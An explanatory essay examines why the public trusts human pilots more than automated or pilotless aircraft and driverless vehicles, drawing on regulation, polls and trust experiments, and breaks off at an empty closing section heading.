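# Why people trust human pilots more than automated vehicles

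## What pilots and automation each do, and what trust means

Automation in aviation means using machines for work that a crew once did by hand. Airliners have carried autopilots since the 1930s. In the early 1950s, a long-haul cockpit could still hold five people: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios, navigation computers and automatic engine monitoring made the last three jobs unnecessary, and since the 1980s manufacturers have designed new airliners for two pilots. Some of the technology for flying with fewer already exists, but in surveys most people say they would not board an airliner with no pilot. Whether they have good reasons depends on what the two pilots do and what people mean by trusting them.

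### An ordinary flight

Three systems do most of the automatic work on a modern airliner. The autopilot moves the controls to hold a heading, height or path, while the autothrottle sets engine power. The pilots enter the route, the aircraft's weight and the winds into the flight management system, a navigation computer that works out the path and speeds and feeds them to the autopilot. On many airliners, fly-by-wire computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the surfaces on the wings and tail. These computers normally block commands on Airbus types that would stall the aircraft or bank it too steeply.

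Before departure the pilots load the route, check the weather at the destination and at alternative airports, and agree on how much fuel to take. One, the pilot flying, controls the aircraft. The other, the pilot monitoring, talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists and watches for mistakes. A pilot flies the takeoff by hand on nearly all airliners, and if an engine fails on the runway, the crew has a second or two to decide whether to stop or take off. The crew usually turns on the autopilot within minutes of leaving the ground.

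From there the flight management system guides the climb and the cruise, and the crew's job is mostly to change the plan when a controller assigns a new altitude, storms block the route, or the engines burn more fuel than forecast. Near the destination, the computer calculates where to start the descent, and the pilots enter headings and speeds one at a time as controllers assign them. In clear weather, a pilot normally switches off the autopilot on the final approach and lands by hand. In a 2019 Undark essay, *As Aviation Becomes Automated, Passengers Still Want Human Pilots*, Stephen Rice and Scott Winter, who study human factors at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, put the hand-flown part of an average Boeing or Airbus flight at three to six minutes, though passengers tend to guess much higher.

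Autopilots hold a path better than people can. An autopilot keeps an airliner within some tens of feet of its set altitude, as accurately in the tenth hour as in the first, and corrects for a gust before a person would notice it. The advantage is greater in thick fog, when the aircraft follows radio beams to the runway and the autopilot lands it in visibility too poor for pilots to legally land by eye.

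Pilots mostly handle the choices between competing goals. If a passenger has chest pains over the ocean, the captain may consult a doctor by radio. The pilots then weigh how ill the passenger is against the weather at the nearest airport, the length of its runway, the distance to a hospital, and whether the aircraft is still too heavy with fuel to land. No system on today's airliners makes that decision. The crew must also sort out conflicting warnings, because the autopilot depends on the same sensors. When the airspeed sensors failed on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to work out what was happening.

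The division of work between pilots and automation can change, though. If the pilot of a small aircraft collapses, a passenger can press a button to make Garmin's emergency landing system pick an airport, fly there and land. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the system in 2020.

Some of the second pilot's work is easy to overlook, such as catching the other pilot's mistakes and noticing when they fall ill. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), examined what would happen if one pilot slept during the cruise while the other flew alone. It drew on simulator experiments, a large survey and interviews with industry. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and nobody caught it until the resting pilot came back and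 the two reviewed the decision together. A pilot can also tell that a colleague is ill from signs such as sweat, a change of skin colour, closing eyes or an input that makes no sense. One simulation study suggested that noticing the illness takes about 90 seconds on average, and Rutten and colleagues found no sensor system that could match a human at it. A sleeping pilot is not an immediate substitute, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking.

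They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety with one pilot at the controls, which is a weaker claim than that one pilot is less safe. Manufacturers had not supplied details of the cockpit systems meant to make up for the missing pilot, and at least one of the simulator experiments had few participants. Still, they list specific gaps, above all in cross-checking, that a better autopilot would not close.

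### Who could be flying

*Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, by Chancey and Politowicz of NASA's Langley Research Center, describes five arrangements for air taxis, small aircraft for short trips across a city. They range from a single pilot aboard to a "system manager" on the ground who sends weather and traffic updates to aircraft that fly themselves. The table adds today's airliner crew to these and combines two kinds of remote pilot who differ only in how much automatic help they get.

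| Arrangement | What people do | Legal with paying passengers? |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilots aboard | Share the flying and the monitoring | Yes; the minimum for airliners in the US and EU |
| One pilot aboard | One person flies and monitors | Only on some small aircraft |
| Remote pilot | One person on the ground flies one aircraft | Not in the US or EU |
| Supervisor of many aircraft | Watches a fleet and takes over an aircraft in trouble | Not in the US or EU |
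| No human control | At most, sends information to the software | Not in the US or EU |

A pilotless aircraft here means one with no pilot aboard, whether or not someone on the ground can step in. China is the notable exception to the table's last column. In March 2025 its aviation authority certified two operators to carry sightseers in a two-seat pilotless aircraft made by EHang. Elsewhere the expected path is slower. *Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility* (Yamac Sagirli, Zhao and Wang, 2024) describes air taxis that start with a pilot aboard and later move to remote piloting, with industry roadmaps placing fully autonomous flight after 2035.

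For airliners, the current debate is over one-pilot operation, meaning one pilot at the controls for all or part of a flight that now needs two. EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats; only certain turboprops may fly with one. Manufacturers had approached EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, about relaxing this. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency has paused its work until there is further research and new cockpit technology. EASA called one-pilot airline flights "extremely complex and not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign by the transport unions' international federation, ITF, demands at least two pilots at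 every stage of every flight. The unions say that jobs are at stake as well as safety.

US rules require a second pilot on aircraft above 12,500 pounds unless the FAA has certified the type for one pilot. From 1984, the agency granted exemptions that let a single pilot fly certain heavier Cessna Citations, but it ended them in September 2026. The FAA reported in its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) that over 18 years these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of Citations certified for one pilot.

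The comparison suggests that flying alone is riskier in a cockpit designed for two, but it does not measure the value of the second pilot. Even the added risk is uncertain, because the FAA divided accidents by the number of aircraft, not by hours flown, and had to make assumptions about who was aboard. The agency also found falsified records and improper checks among the firms and examiners who qualified these pilots, so poor training may explain part of the gap. Ryan (2026), in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, reports that the head of the FAA would consider a new route to single-pilot flying, with more training and changes to the aircraft.

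### Souls on board

When a pilot declares an emergency, an American controller first needs to know which aircraft is calling, what is wrong and what the pilot wants to do. Once help is under way, the controller asks for more information. The list in the FAA's *Emergency Assistance*, part of the controllers' manual, includes "Fuel remaining in time" and "Number of people on board". On recordings of emergencies, controllers often ask for "souls on board" instead. Both phrases mean the number of living people on the aircraft, including crew.

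Calling the people aboard an aircraft "souls" is a custom. In NATCA's *The Mystery of 'Souls on Board'* (2016), an FAA article that the controllers' union reposted, controllers recall learning the word in training or "by legend", and none can say where it came from. Ships' companies counted souls long before aircraft existed. The controllers' handbook has called for the number of people aboard since at least 1980, and the international flight plan form counts "persons on board". Some FAA staff remember an emergency checklist that used "souls". The agency reworded it, partly because of the abbreviation SOB and partly because a listener might think "souls" meant the dead. A few official documents use "souls on board", including the FAA's list of aeronautical contractions. The FAA's *Aircraft Rescue and Fire Fighting Communications* (2024), guidance for airport fire crews, defines it as the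 total number of passengers and crew.

Controllers use the fuel remaining, expressed as time, to work out how long the aircraft can stay up and which airports it can reach. Firefighters use the fuel's weight to judge how much there is to burn, so the fire commander must get a new figure if the crew has dumped fuel. Rescuers use the count of people aboard to know how many to look for. Ticket sales would be a poor guide to that count because they leave out the pilots and cabin crew, and can miss infants on laps and off-duty staff in spare seats.

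When asked how many people are on board, a pilot in the aircraft counts herself, while a remote pilot would not. The pilot on board shares the passengers' risk, meaning that a crash that hurt them would hurt her too.

### What trust means

In an often-cited 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as "an attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. A passenger who could not be hurt, or who knew for certain how the flight would end, would not need to trust either one.

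Lee and See proposed three bases for trust in automation, which Chancey and Politowicz also apply to pilots. Performance is what the agent does, such as a pilot's record of safe landings. Process is how the agent does it, such as whether a pilot works through a checklist or guesses. Purpose is why the agent is there. A pilot differs sharply from a computer in purpose because she, like her passengers, wants to get home.

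Confidence in a machine's ability covers only its performance, so someone can believe that an autopilot lands better in fog than any human and still, without contradiction, refuse to fly without a pilot. Chancey and Politowicz found some evidence that people separate these two judgments. In their vignette experiment, 200 Americans each read a short scenario about an air taxi under one of the five arrangements, assigned at random, and then answered the same questions. Readers whose pilot sat on the ground and did all the flying rated their trust in that pilot at 57 out of 100, compared with 68 for a pilot aboard.

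The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third factor. Doubts about the remote pilot's process and purpose lowered people's intention to fly, but doubts about performance had no reliable effect. Each group had only about 40 people, and some estimates were barely distinguishable from zero, so this is only a hint that a passenger who wants the pilot aboard may not be thinking about skill.

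"I trust the pilot more" can therefore stand for several different beliefs, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others:

- Pilots are better at routine flight. This is a claim about performance, and a weak one, given how little of an ordinary flight they now fly by hand.
- Pilots are better in novel conditions, situations that neither the crew's training nor the system's designers foresaw. An autopilot's precision in the cruise is no reply to this. Accident reports bear on it, though they tilt the picture, since investigators write up crashes far more fully than the trouble that crews quietly sort out.
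- The pilot shares the risk and so will try harder. This concerns purpose. A remote pilot could have the same licence and the same skill and would still lack it.
- There is someone to hold responsible. Strictly this is not trust in Lee and See's sense, because blame comes after the harm. It helps a passenger arrive safely only if the prospect of blame makes people more careful beforehand, and it applies to a remote pilot or a manufacturer as much as to a captain.
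- Nobody has properly checked the software. A passenger can accept that a system has worked so far and still doubt that anyone could know it will meet the regulators' target, which is that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should be expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

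## What people say when surveyed

A passenger might refuse to fly without a pilot because of any of those five beliefs, but most pollsters record only the refusal. They have asked about cars far more often than about aircraft, so the newest figures are about road and rail vehicles.

### Cars and trains

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026) found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. The other countries were France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Most of these were also uncomfortable, according to *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World In Detesting* (2026), an account of the study on the car-news site AutoSpies. Singapore was the outlier, with 43% positive. Few Britons could have answered from experience, since driverless taxis appeared in London only after the city's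 transport authority licensed them in August 2026.

Many people are reluctant to ride in driverless cars as well as uneasy about having them on the roads. In January 2026, YouGov asked 5,168 British adults how willing they would be to travel in "a vehicle with no human driver on board" if the law allowed it (*And if they were allowed on British roads, how willing or unwilling*, 2026). Of those asked, 23% were willing and 68% unwilling, including 43% who were very unwilling.

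Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, which research institutes collected between late 2022 and early 2026. When asked "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" on a scale from 0 to 10, 57% answered 0 to 3, which the researchers counted as uncomfortable. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, and people in the Philippines were the least comfortable. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was between people in the same country.

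In June 2026, the Greater London Authority, the capital's regional government, had YouGov ask 1,053 Londoners to choose up to three concerns about driverless taxis. In its *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), 48% chose the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations, 41% chose the risk of collisions and 39% chose technical failure. Only 28% chose the absence of a human driver, so Londoners seem to worry less about that than about how the vehicle would handle unexpected situations.

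Job losses came sixth in that list, at 25%, but they were Britons' biggest fear in the eight-country study, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026), an article in the magazine Auto Express. Londoners may differ from other Britons, or people may have been answering different questions. Either way, no single ranking of worries deserves much weight.

People can feel unsafe in driverless cars without expecting them to cause more crashes. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars poll results*, 61% of Americans polled would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car, against 12% in a car that a person drives. Only 34% thought that widespread driverless cars would increase the number of people killed or injured in traffic accidents, so at least 27% would feel unsafe without expecting an increase. Some of them may have been unsure, or thought the cars safe on average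 but not for them.

People are more comfortable with self-driving trains than with self-driving cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Underground services, especially with a staff member on board. Most were uncomfortable with self-driving cars, although YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that they tended to believe these would one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. A staff member might reassure passengers by being able to take over the controls, lead an evacuation or deal with a threatening passenger. Staff would also share the passengers' risk, but so would everyone else on the train, so shared risk alone doesn't seem to explain why their presence would matter more.

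Few surveys cover both aircraft and other vehicles. London Loves Business, a news site, published one conducted in six places. It probably dates from about 2019, because respondents also said what they thought roads would be like in 2039. The figures are the percentages of respondents who were somewhat or very comfortable with each idea.

| | Australia | China | Hong Kong | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
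| Driverless trains | 36 | 59 | 32 | 58 | 31 | 28 |
| Driverless taxis | 25 | 55 | 15 | 29 | 23 | 25 |
| Driverless buses | 25 | 56 | 15 | 32 | 22 | 24 |
| Boats without a captain | 20 | 48 | 17 | 22 | 18 | 23 |
| Pilotless aircraft | 15 | 50 | 13 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| Drones delivering parcels | 38 | 71 | 29 | 50 | 31 | 39 |

Pilotless aircraft came last everywhere except China, where people were slightly less comfortable with boats. Trains did best of the vehicles that carry people. One likely reason is that, unlike an aircraft, a train in trouble can usually stop where it is. Parcel drones also fly without a pilot, but roughly twice as many people in Britain and the US accepted them as accepted pilotless aircraft, so a large part of the objection is to having people on board.

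### Aircraft with no pilot

Journalists most often quote a 2017 survey in which the Swiss bank UBS asked about 8,000 people whether they would take a flight without a pilot. Of those surveyed, 54% said they were unlikely to, 17% said they were likely to, and 29% leaned neither way. Those who said they were unlikely to did not necessarily rule it out.

Surveys do not establish a clear trend in people's willingness to fly without a pilot. Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, cite a 2003 survey in which 10.5% were prepared to be passengers on an aircraft with no pilot, and a 2015 survey in which 34.8% were more likely than not to be willing. They conclude that attitudes are changing, but UBS found 17% two years after the 2015 survey. The samples and questions differed each time, which could easily explain the whole rise and fall.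 Comparing answers within the 2003 survey is more useful. About half of the same respondents thought the technology acceptable for carrying cargo.

Most later polls come from trade unions. In a 2024 poll by the ITF, the transport unions' federation, 76% of respondents were uncomfortable with flying on a plane without a pilot on board, according to Flying's *Global Transport Workers Push Back Against Single-Pilot Operations*. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the US pilots' union, also commissioned a poll, and wrote in a 2024 Fortune op-ed that nearly 80% of American adults would feel less safe if someone flew the aircraft remotely.

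These sponsors are campaigning against smaller crews. ALPA's *Global Transport Workers Unite Against Single-Pilot Operations* (2024) announces both the federation's survey and a resolution, drafted by ALPA, that commits the federation to fight any cut in crew numbers. The federation (ITF) later joined the international associations of airline pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) in submitting *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper opposing one-pilot operation, to the United Nations' aviation agency. A sponsor with a stake in the result chooses the wording and decides whether to publish. "Uncomfortable" is also easier to admit to than "I would not board", and this difference alone could account for much of the gap between the federation's 76% and UBS's 54%.

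Still, the reluctance also appears outside union polls. UBS, which had no pilots' jobs to protect, found more than half of people unwilling, and the comfort figures in the table are as low as any the unions report. The unions' polls are reasonable evidence that most people would rather have a pilot, though weak evidence of how many would refuse.

### Why one sample gave two answers

*Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft*, published by researchers at Kingston University London in December 2025, reports a survey of 312 passengers. Of these, 23% said they would definitely or probably board a pilotless aircraft, and 61% said they were unlikely or very unlikely to. But when asked whether they would consider it if such aircraft had a better safety record than human-operated ones, 78% said they were likely (47%) or highly likely (31%) to.

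At least 39% of the sample, or about 120 people, must have given both answers, because 61% said they were unlikely to board and 78% said they were likely to board given the better record (61 + 78 − 100 = 39).

Those 120 people were not necessarily confused, because a person can sensibly say no to an aircraft they doubt is safe and yes once they are shown that it is. Someone asked only about a "pilotless aircraft" has to guess how safe it would be, since no pilotless airliner has ever carried passengers, and 68% of the sample had low or very low confidence in automation that handled every phase of a flight. The question about the safety record specified a better record than that of human crews, which removes much of the uncertainty that makes trust necessary. The Londoners who dislike driverless cars but expect them to become as safe as human drivers are in a similar position.

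Most of the refusal in the Kingston sample seems to have been about performance. At first 61% refused to fly, but only 19% were still unlikely to fly with the better record. If all of that 19% had refused at first, they would be less than a third of the refusers. So at most about a third of the refusers had an objection that no safety record could remove, such as insisting on a pilot who shares the risk.

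The 78% is probably too high, though. The researchers told respondents that the aircraft was safer, and it feels foolish to turn down the safer aircraft on a form. They acknowledge that respondents may have given answers that made themselves look good. They also did not specify how long the safety record would be or who would verify it. A real record would begin with very few flights, and people would have to be aboard before the aircraft had been shown to be safe. Respondents recognised this problem and favoured starting with cargo or smaller crews.

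The 312 respondents, recruited online and through social media, don't represent the flying public either. Some 93% were between 18 and 34, and two-thirds were men. The researchers expect young people to be more willing to adopt new technology, which would make 23% an overestimate. Having so many men in the sample could plausibly inflate the figure, since men were more likely than women to say they would use a driverless taxi in the GLA's poll. But in that poll Londoners aged 35 to 49 were more likely to say so than other age groups, so the effect of the sample's youth is unclear. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent, with the share worried about cybersecurity given as 64% in the abstract and 62% in the results.

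The Kingston researchers asked 15 professional pilots similar questions. Fourteen agreed that automation had made flying safer, and 12 opposed taking pilots out of the cockpit altogether. Only one thought a pilotless aircraft could match human decisions in an emergency. The sample was small, and about 70% of the pilots saw the technology as a long-term threat to pilots' jobs, but they drew the same distinction as the passengers between automation that helps a pilot and automation that replaces one.

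### One pilot instead of two

People are more evenly divided about removing one pilot than about removing both. Stewart and Harris, at Coventry University, began with four focus groups totaling 18 people, 14 of them women. At the end, nine said they would fly on an airliner with one pilot, six said they would not, and three were unsure.

Every focus group brought up the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot alone in the cockpit deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain. People worried about a heart attack, a drunk pilot, tiredness on a long flight, and having nobody to do the "sense checking". Rutten and colleagues later listed a similar gap in cross-checking for EASA. Some participants asked about hacking. Others wanted the results of test flights, and participants generally considered one-pilot airliners "dangerous until proven safe". Several said they would feel better if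 somebody on the ground could take over, perhaps because they had in mind a ground pilot who backs up the one aboard. In ALPA's poll, by contrast, remote operation made people feel less safe.

Stewart and Harris then turned these themes into an online questionnaire, which 117 people in Britain answered. The main item asked how strongly they agreed or disagreed, on a seven-point scale, that they would take a short-haul flight with only one pilot. Among the 109 people with complete answers, 45.9% were willing, 5.5% were in between and 48.6% were not. The sample was not random, since anyone with the link could take part, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way on the 45.9%.

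Factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, produced three groups. They covered the state of the pilot (rested, healthy, able to manage the workload), trust in the technology, and the ticket price together with the airline's reputation. A statistical model used people's scores on these groups to classify them as willing, in-between or unwilling, and got 86.2% right. Calling everyone unwilling would have got 48.6% right. The state of the pilot carried the most weight in the model, and price and reputation the least.

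The model's 86.2% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the questions about the pilot's state and the fare end with the words "I would be willing to fly by this means", so Stewart and Harris were using people's stated willingness to fly under slightly better conditions to predict whether they would fly. They also tested the model on the same 109 people they had used to build it, and it put none of the six in-between people in the right group. Their results still support the modest finding that people think about the pilot, the machine and the fare somewhat separately.

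A 2023 poll of 1,022 Australian adults for the Australian and International Pilots Association (AIPA) was much more negative, with 89% saying they would feel less safe with one pilot at the controls instead of two or more. The union has the same kind of stake as ALPA, but the wording matters at least as much here. The question compared two arrangements, so nearly everyone who thinks a second pilot is useful should answer "less safe", including people who would fly anyway. In the whole sample, 24% felt only a little less safe. The 83% who would be more hesitant to book is a more informative figure, though people who hesitate may still book. Both results could be true of the same population, with about half willing to take a short flight with one pilot and almost all preferring two.

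### What passengers think pilots do

People answering these questions compare a pilotless aircraft with their idea of an ordinary flight, which seems to be wrong. Rice and Winter found that passengers greatly overestimate how long pilots fly by hand. Yet 94% of Stewart and Harris's respondents knew that there are two pilots in the cockpit.

The error is understandable because passengers sit behind a locked door and can't see the pilots work. They hear the captain's voice and feel every turn, but can't tell whether a pilot or a computer made it. Films also shape their impressions, and tend to show emergencies rather than uneventful flights on autopilot. One focus group member cited *Sully*, about the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, to explain why humans need to be able to override automation.

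This mistake affects what people mean when they say they would refuse to fly on a pilotless plane. To someone who thinks pilots steer for hours, "pilotless" sounds like handing nearly all the flying to an untried machine, when the machine already does most of it. Some of the stated fear is probably of a change that happened decades ago. But correcting the mistake might not win people over. A passenger who learns that pilots hand-fly for five minutes might conclude that they are there for emergencies, which is the best reason to want them. The Londoners who put unexpected situations at the top of their list were already thinking along these lines.

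### Answers without a ticket

Nobody who answered these surveys had to buy anything. The closest to a real purchase was an October 2025 YouGov survey, which asked 1,000 British adults to choose between a taxi with a driver and one without, at the same price and convenience, and 85% chose the driver. The survey doesn't show how many would still choose the driver if the driverless taxi were cheaper. Taxi firms and airlines would remove the operator largely to save money, and they might pass some of the savings on to passengers.

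Price influenced some of the people Stewart and Harris spoke to. One would fly with a single pilot "if it was cheaper", while another would "rather pay more and be super safe". Their questionnaire included fares 20% and 50% lower, but respondents neither paid for a ticket nor gave up a trip by answering. Actual travellers choose between particular flights, and the one without a pilot might be the only one that gets them to a wedding on time.

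It is hard to say which way surveys about pilotless airliners are biased. People may overstate their refusal because it is easy to say no to something unfamiliar. The experience of passengers who have ridden in driverless vehicles could help test this. People may also overstate their willingness, since it is easier to imagine boarding than to do it. An airline deciding whether to buy such an aircraft could not use these percentages to forecast ticket sales.

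## What experiments show about trust, speed and blame

Experimenters can separate some of people's possible reasons for refusing a pilotless aircraft by changing one thing at a time. In a vignette experiment like NASA's study of air taxis, participants read versions of a scenario that differ in a single detail, such as who flies the aircraft. Researchers assign the versions at random, so the groups should be similar in age, nervousness and flying experience, and a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance comes from that detail. Some researchers instead show every version to every person and compare each person's answers. This takes fewer people, but participants can easily guess what the researchers are interested in, which tends to exaggerate the differences.

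Nobody boards anything in either design. The experiments are better evidence about which details matter to people than about how many would fly.

### Who flies and who is aboard

In *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions* (2014), Rice, Kraemer and colleagues asked 104 Americans and 97 Indians to imagine flights between two major cities. The aircraft had a pilot in the cockpit, a fully autonomous autopilot, or a pilot on the ground with a remote control. The passenger was the participant, the participant's child or a work colleague. Everyone rated all nine combinations for comfort, trust and willingness to fly, from −3 to +3. The three ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them.

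The kind of pilot affected ratings far more than the other factors did. With the effects of the other factors set aside, it accounted for 70% of the variation in ratings, compared with 25% for the choice of passenger and 10% for nationality. These shares overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. Participants of both nationalities gave the pilot in the cockpit a clearly positive rating and the other two arrangements a negative one.

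Participants rated the remote pilot as low as the autopilot. If people mainly wanted human judgement in charge, the remote pilot should have been rated between the autopilot and a pilot aboard. But some participants may have worried about losing the radio link, and seeing all three arrangements side by side probably made the differences in ratings larger. In NASA's experiment, where each reader saw only one arrangement, a remote pilot who did all the flying scored only 11 points lower than a pilot aboard on a 100-point scale.

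Participants were more negative about flights that carried their child and less negative about flights that carried a colleague, although not all of these differences were statistically significant. A child on board doesn't make a pilot less skilled, so the ratings can't only be estimates of how well the aircraft will fly. They also reflect how much the participant has to lose, which fits Lee and See's definition of trust, with its emphasis on vulnerability.

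Americans were generally more positive than Indians about the pilot in the cockpit and more negative about the alternatives. Rice and colleagues attribute this to India's more collectivist culture, where they argue people trust authorities to approve only what is safe, but they did not measure participants' collectivism or trust in authorities. Indian ratings were closer to the middle of the scale for both the pilot and the alternatives, which could also happen if Indian participants avoided extreme answers. Indians who do paid online tasks in English are also not typical of the country's population.

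In *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly*, members of the same research group (Ragbir, Baugh and colleagues, 2018) described to participants an airliner with nobody in the cockpit and one person on the ground who could take over in an emergency. They varied the weather, the wind and the length of the flight. The 161 Americans were unwilling to fly except in perfect conditions, while the 137 Indians were willing except in the worst, a long flight through snow and strong wind. Since there was no version with a pilot, it isn't clear how much of this is about automation, as many people also dislike flying through snow with a pilot aboard.

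In written comments, participants most often named less human error and fatigue as the advantages of an autopilot (64% of the Americans' comments and 43% of the Indians'). The disadvantage they named most often was the absence of a human pilot, especially in emergencies and unforeseen conditions (54% and 80%). Another 30% of the Americans' comments on disadvantages were about hacking, reliability and distrust of computers. People can evidently believe that an autopilot makes fewer routine mistakes and still want a human pilot there for emergencies and unforeseen conditions.

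### Fear and other feelings

Rice and Winter (2015), in *Which Passenger Emotions Mediate the Relationship Between Type of Pilot Configuration*, ran two studies that varied the number of pilots aboard and whether someone flew the aircraft remotely. Participants rated their feelings about each arrangement and their willingness to fly. Mediation analysis gave strong evidence that anger, fear and happiness mediated the effect of the pilot arrangement on willingness to fly. The anger may mean that some people think the airline is saving money at their expense by removing a pilot.

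This kind of analysis is limited because the researchers could change the crew but not people's fear. Someone who concludes, after careful thought, that a remote pilot is dangerous will also report being afraid. In that case the fear follows from a judgement about risk, and emotion has not replaced judgement.

In a later experiment, Gao, Lu and three co-authors used a questionnaire in Chinese to compare flights with one and two pilots, on the assumption that both were equally safe. People still preferred two pilots. Those who felt more negatively about the one-pilot flight tended to report lower trust, and lower trust was associated with less willingness to fly and less acceptance of risk. The researchers call this the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky something is by how they feel about it.

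Asking participants to assume equal safety works only to the extent that they believe it. Rutten and colleagues found that nobody could yet demonstrate equal safety, so any participant who doubted it had reason to. Gao and Lu also found that people were less tolerant of risk from an intelligent autonomous system on the two-pilot flights. They put this down to people's mental picture of two pilots in the cockpit.

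### Landing in fog

In these experiments, participants could reasonably suspect that the flight with fewer pilots was more dangerous. In *From Fear to Trust*, Wynns and Amir chose a situation where automation has a proven advantage, a landing at night in fog. After a preliminary survey of 885 people about a dozen air travel scenarios, they ran two studies with 2,431 participants in total, having preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Each participant read that a human pilot was landing the airliner, that an autopilot was, or nothing about who was flying, and then rated how safe they would feel. People felt less safe with the autopilot. General anxiety, education and experience of air travel did not change this effect.

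Preferring a human pilot to an automatic landing in thick fog is probably the clearest case of passengers choosing the worse option. When the fog is too thick for pilots to land legally by eye, they have to land automatically or divert to another airport. The participants may not have known this, though, and anyone who has driven in fog can understand wanting a careful person at the controls.

People's sense of safety depended partly on what they thought the pilot was doing. In a fourth study with 1,208 people, Wynns and Amir added a version that described the pilot and the autopilot as a team, and people felt safer with this version than with the autopilot alone. Their mediation analysis suggests this is because the team description reduced concern that the pilot was not paying attention (a coefficient of −0.444), and that concern reduced the sense of safety (−0.366). Multiplying the two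 gives a modest improvement of about 0.16 by this route.

Passengers who hear "autopilot" seem to picture a pilot with nothing to do. Airlines could correct this cheaply and truthfully, because crews do monitor automatic landings closely. But the correction reassures people because a pilot is involved, so it doesn't help an airline that wants to fly without one.

### Trust and blame on the ground and on the road

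Air traffic control is a useful comparison because controllers are highly trained, passengers depend on them completely, and controllers would not be hurt in a crash. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) compared it with driving by surveying 301 people in Britain and then a nationally representative sample of 988. Each participant read about an AI that was either a tool that did calculations for a human, a trainee that acted under human supervision, or a manager that did everything with no human intervention. Participants rated the human and the AI from 1 to 10, for both air traffic control and driving. One of the researchers works for NATS, the British air traffic control company, which was a partner in the project that funded the study.

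The table gives the ratings implied by the researchers' regression estimates. The first three rows come from the representative sample, with the AI as a tool, and the rest come from the smaller sample.

| | Human controller | AI controller | Human driver | AI driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8.8 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Trust after a mistake, now fixed | 7.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Blame for the mistake | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
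| Capability | 8.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Robustness | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Honesty | 8.3 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Predictability | 7.7 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Cooperativeness | 7.7 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 7.7 |

People trusted the human more in both jobs and under all three arrangements. The gap was wider for controllers, who sit safely on the ground, than for drivers, who would be in the crash. Shared risk therefore can't be the only reason people prefer humans, though it might add to their trust in pilots.

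Of the ratings, robustness bears most directly on novel conditions. Mei and colleagues define it as the ability to minimise errors or keep behaving acceptably in exceptional or unforeseen conditions. People rated the human higher, by 1.4 points for air traffic control and about 1 point for driving. This fits the idea that people expect humans to cope better with the unforeseen, but the gaps in capability and honesty were slightly larger, so unforeseen conditions don't stand out as a special weakness of machines. People may have answered most of the questions from a general impression that humans are better, though not all, since they rated the AI driver as more cooperative than the human one. The question also asked only how "robust" each operator was, and many people would not take that word to mean coping with surprises.

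People blamed the AI somewhat more than the human overall, but this depended on the AI's role. They blamed the AI more when it was a tool whose miscalculation led the human to make a bad decision, and when it was a manager that made the bad decision alone. They blamed the human more when the AI was a trainee that made the bad decision and the human supervisor failed to step in. One explanation that fits all three results is that people blame whoever introduced the error, unless catching it was someone else's job. If so, a person on the ground supervising a fleet of pilotless aircraft would take much of the blame for the software's mistakes.

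Mei and colleagues report in their results that humans lose more trust than AI after a mistake, but in their discussion that AI loses more. By their estimates, trust fell by about 1.5 points for the human controller and 1.3 for the AI controller, and by 1.0 for the human driver and 1.2 for the AI driver. These differences are too small to support either claim. But people clearly trusted a human who had just made a mistake more than an AI that had not yet made one.

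### How much safer a machine has to be

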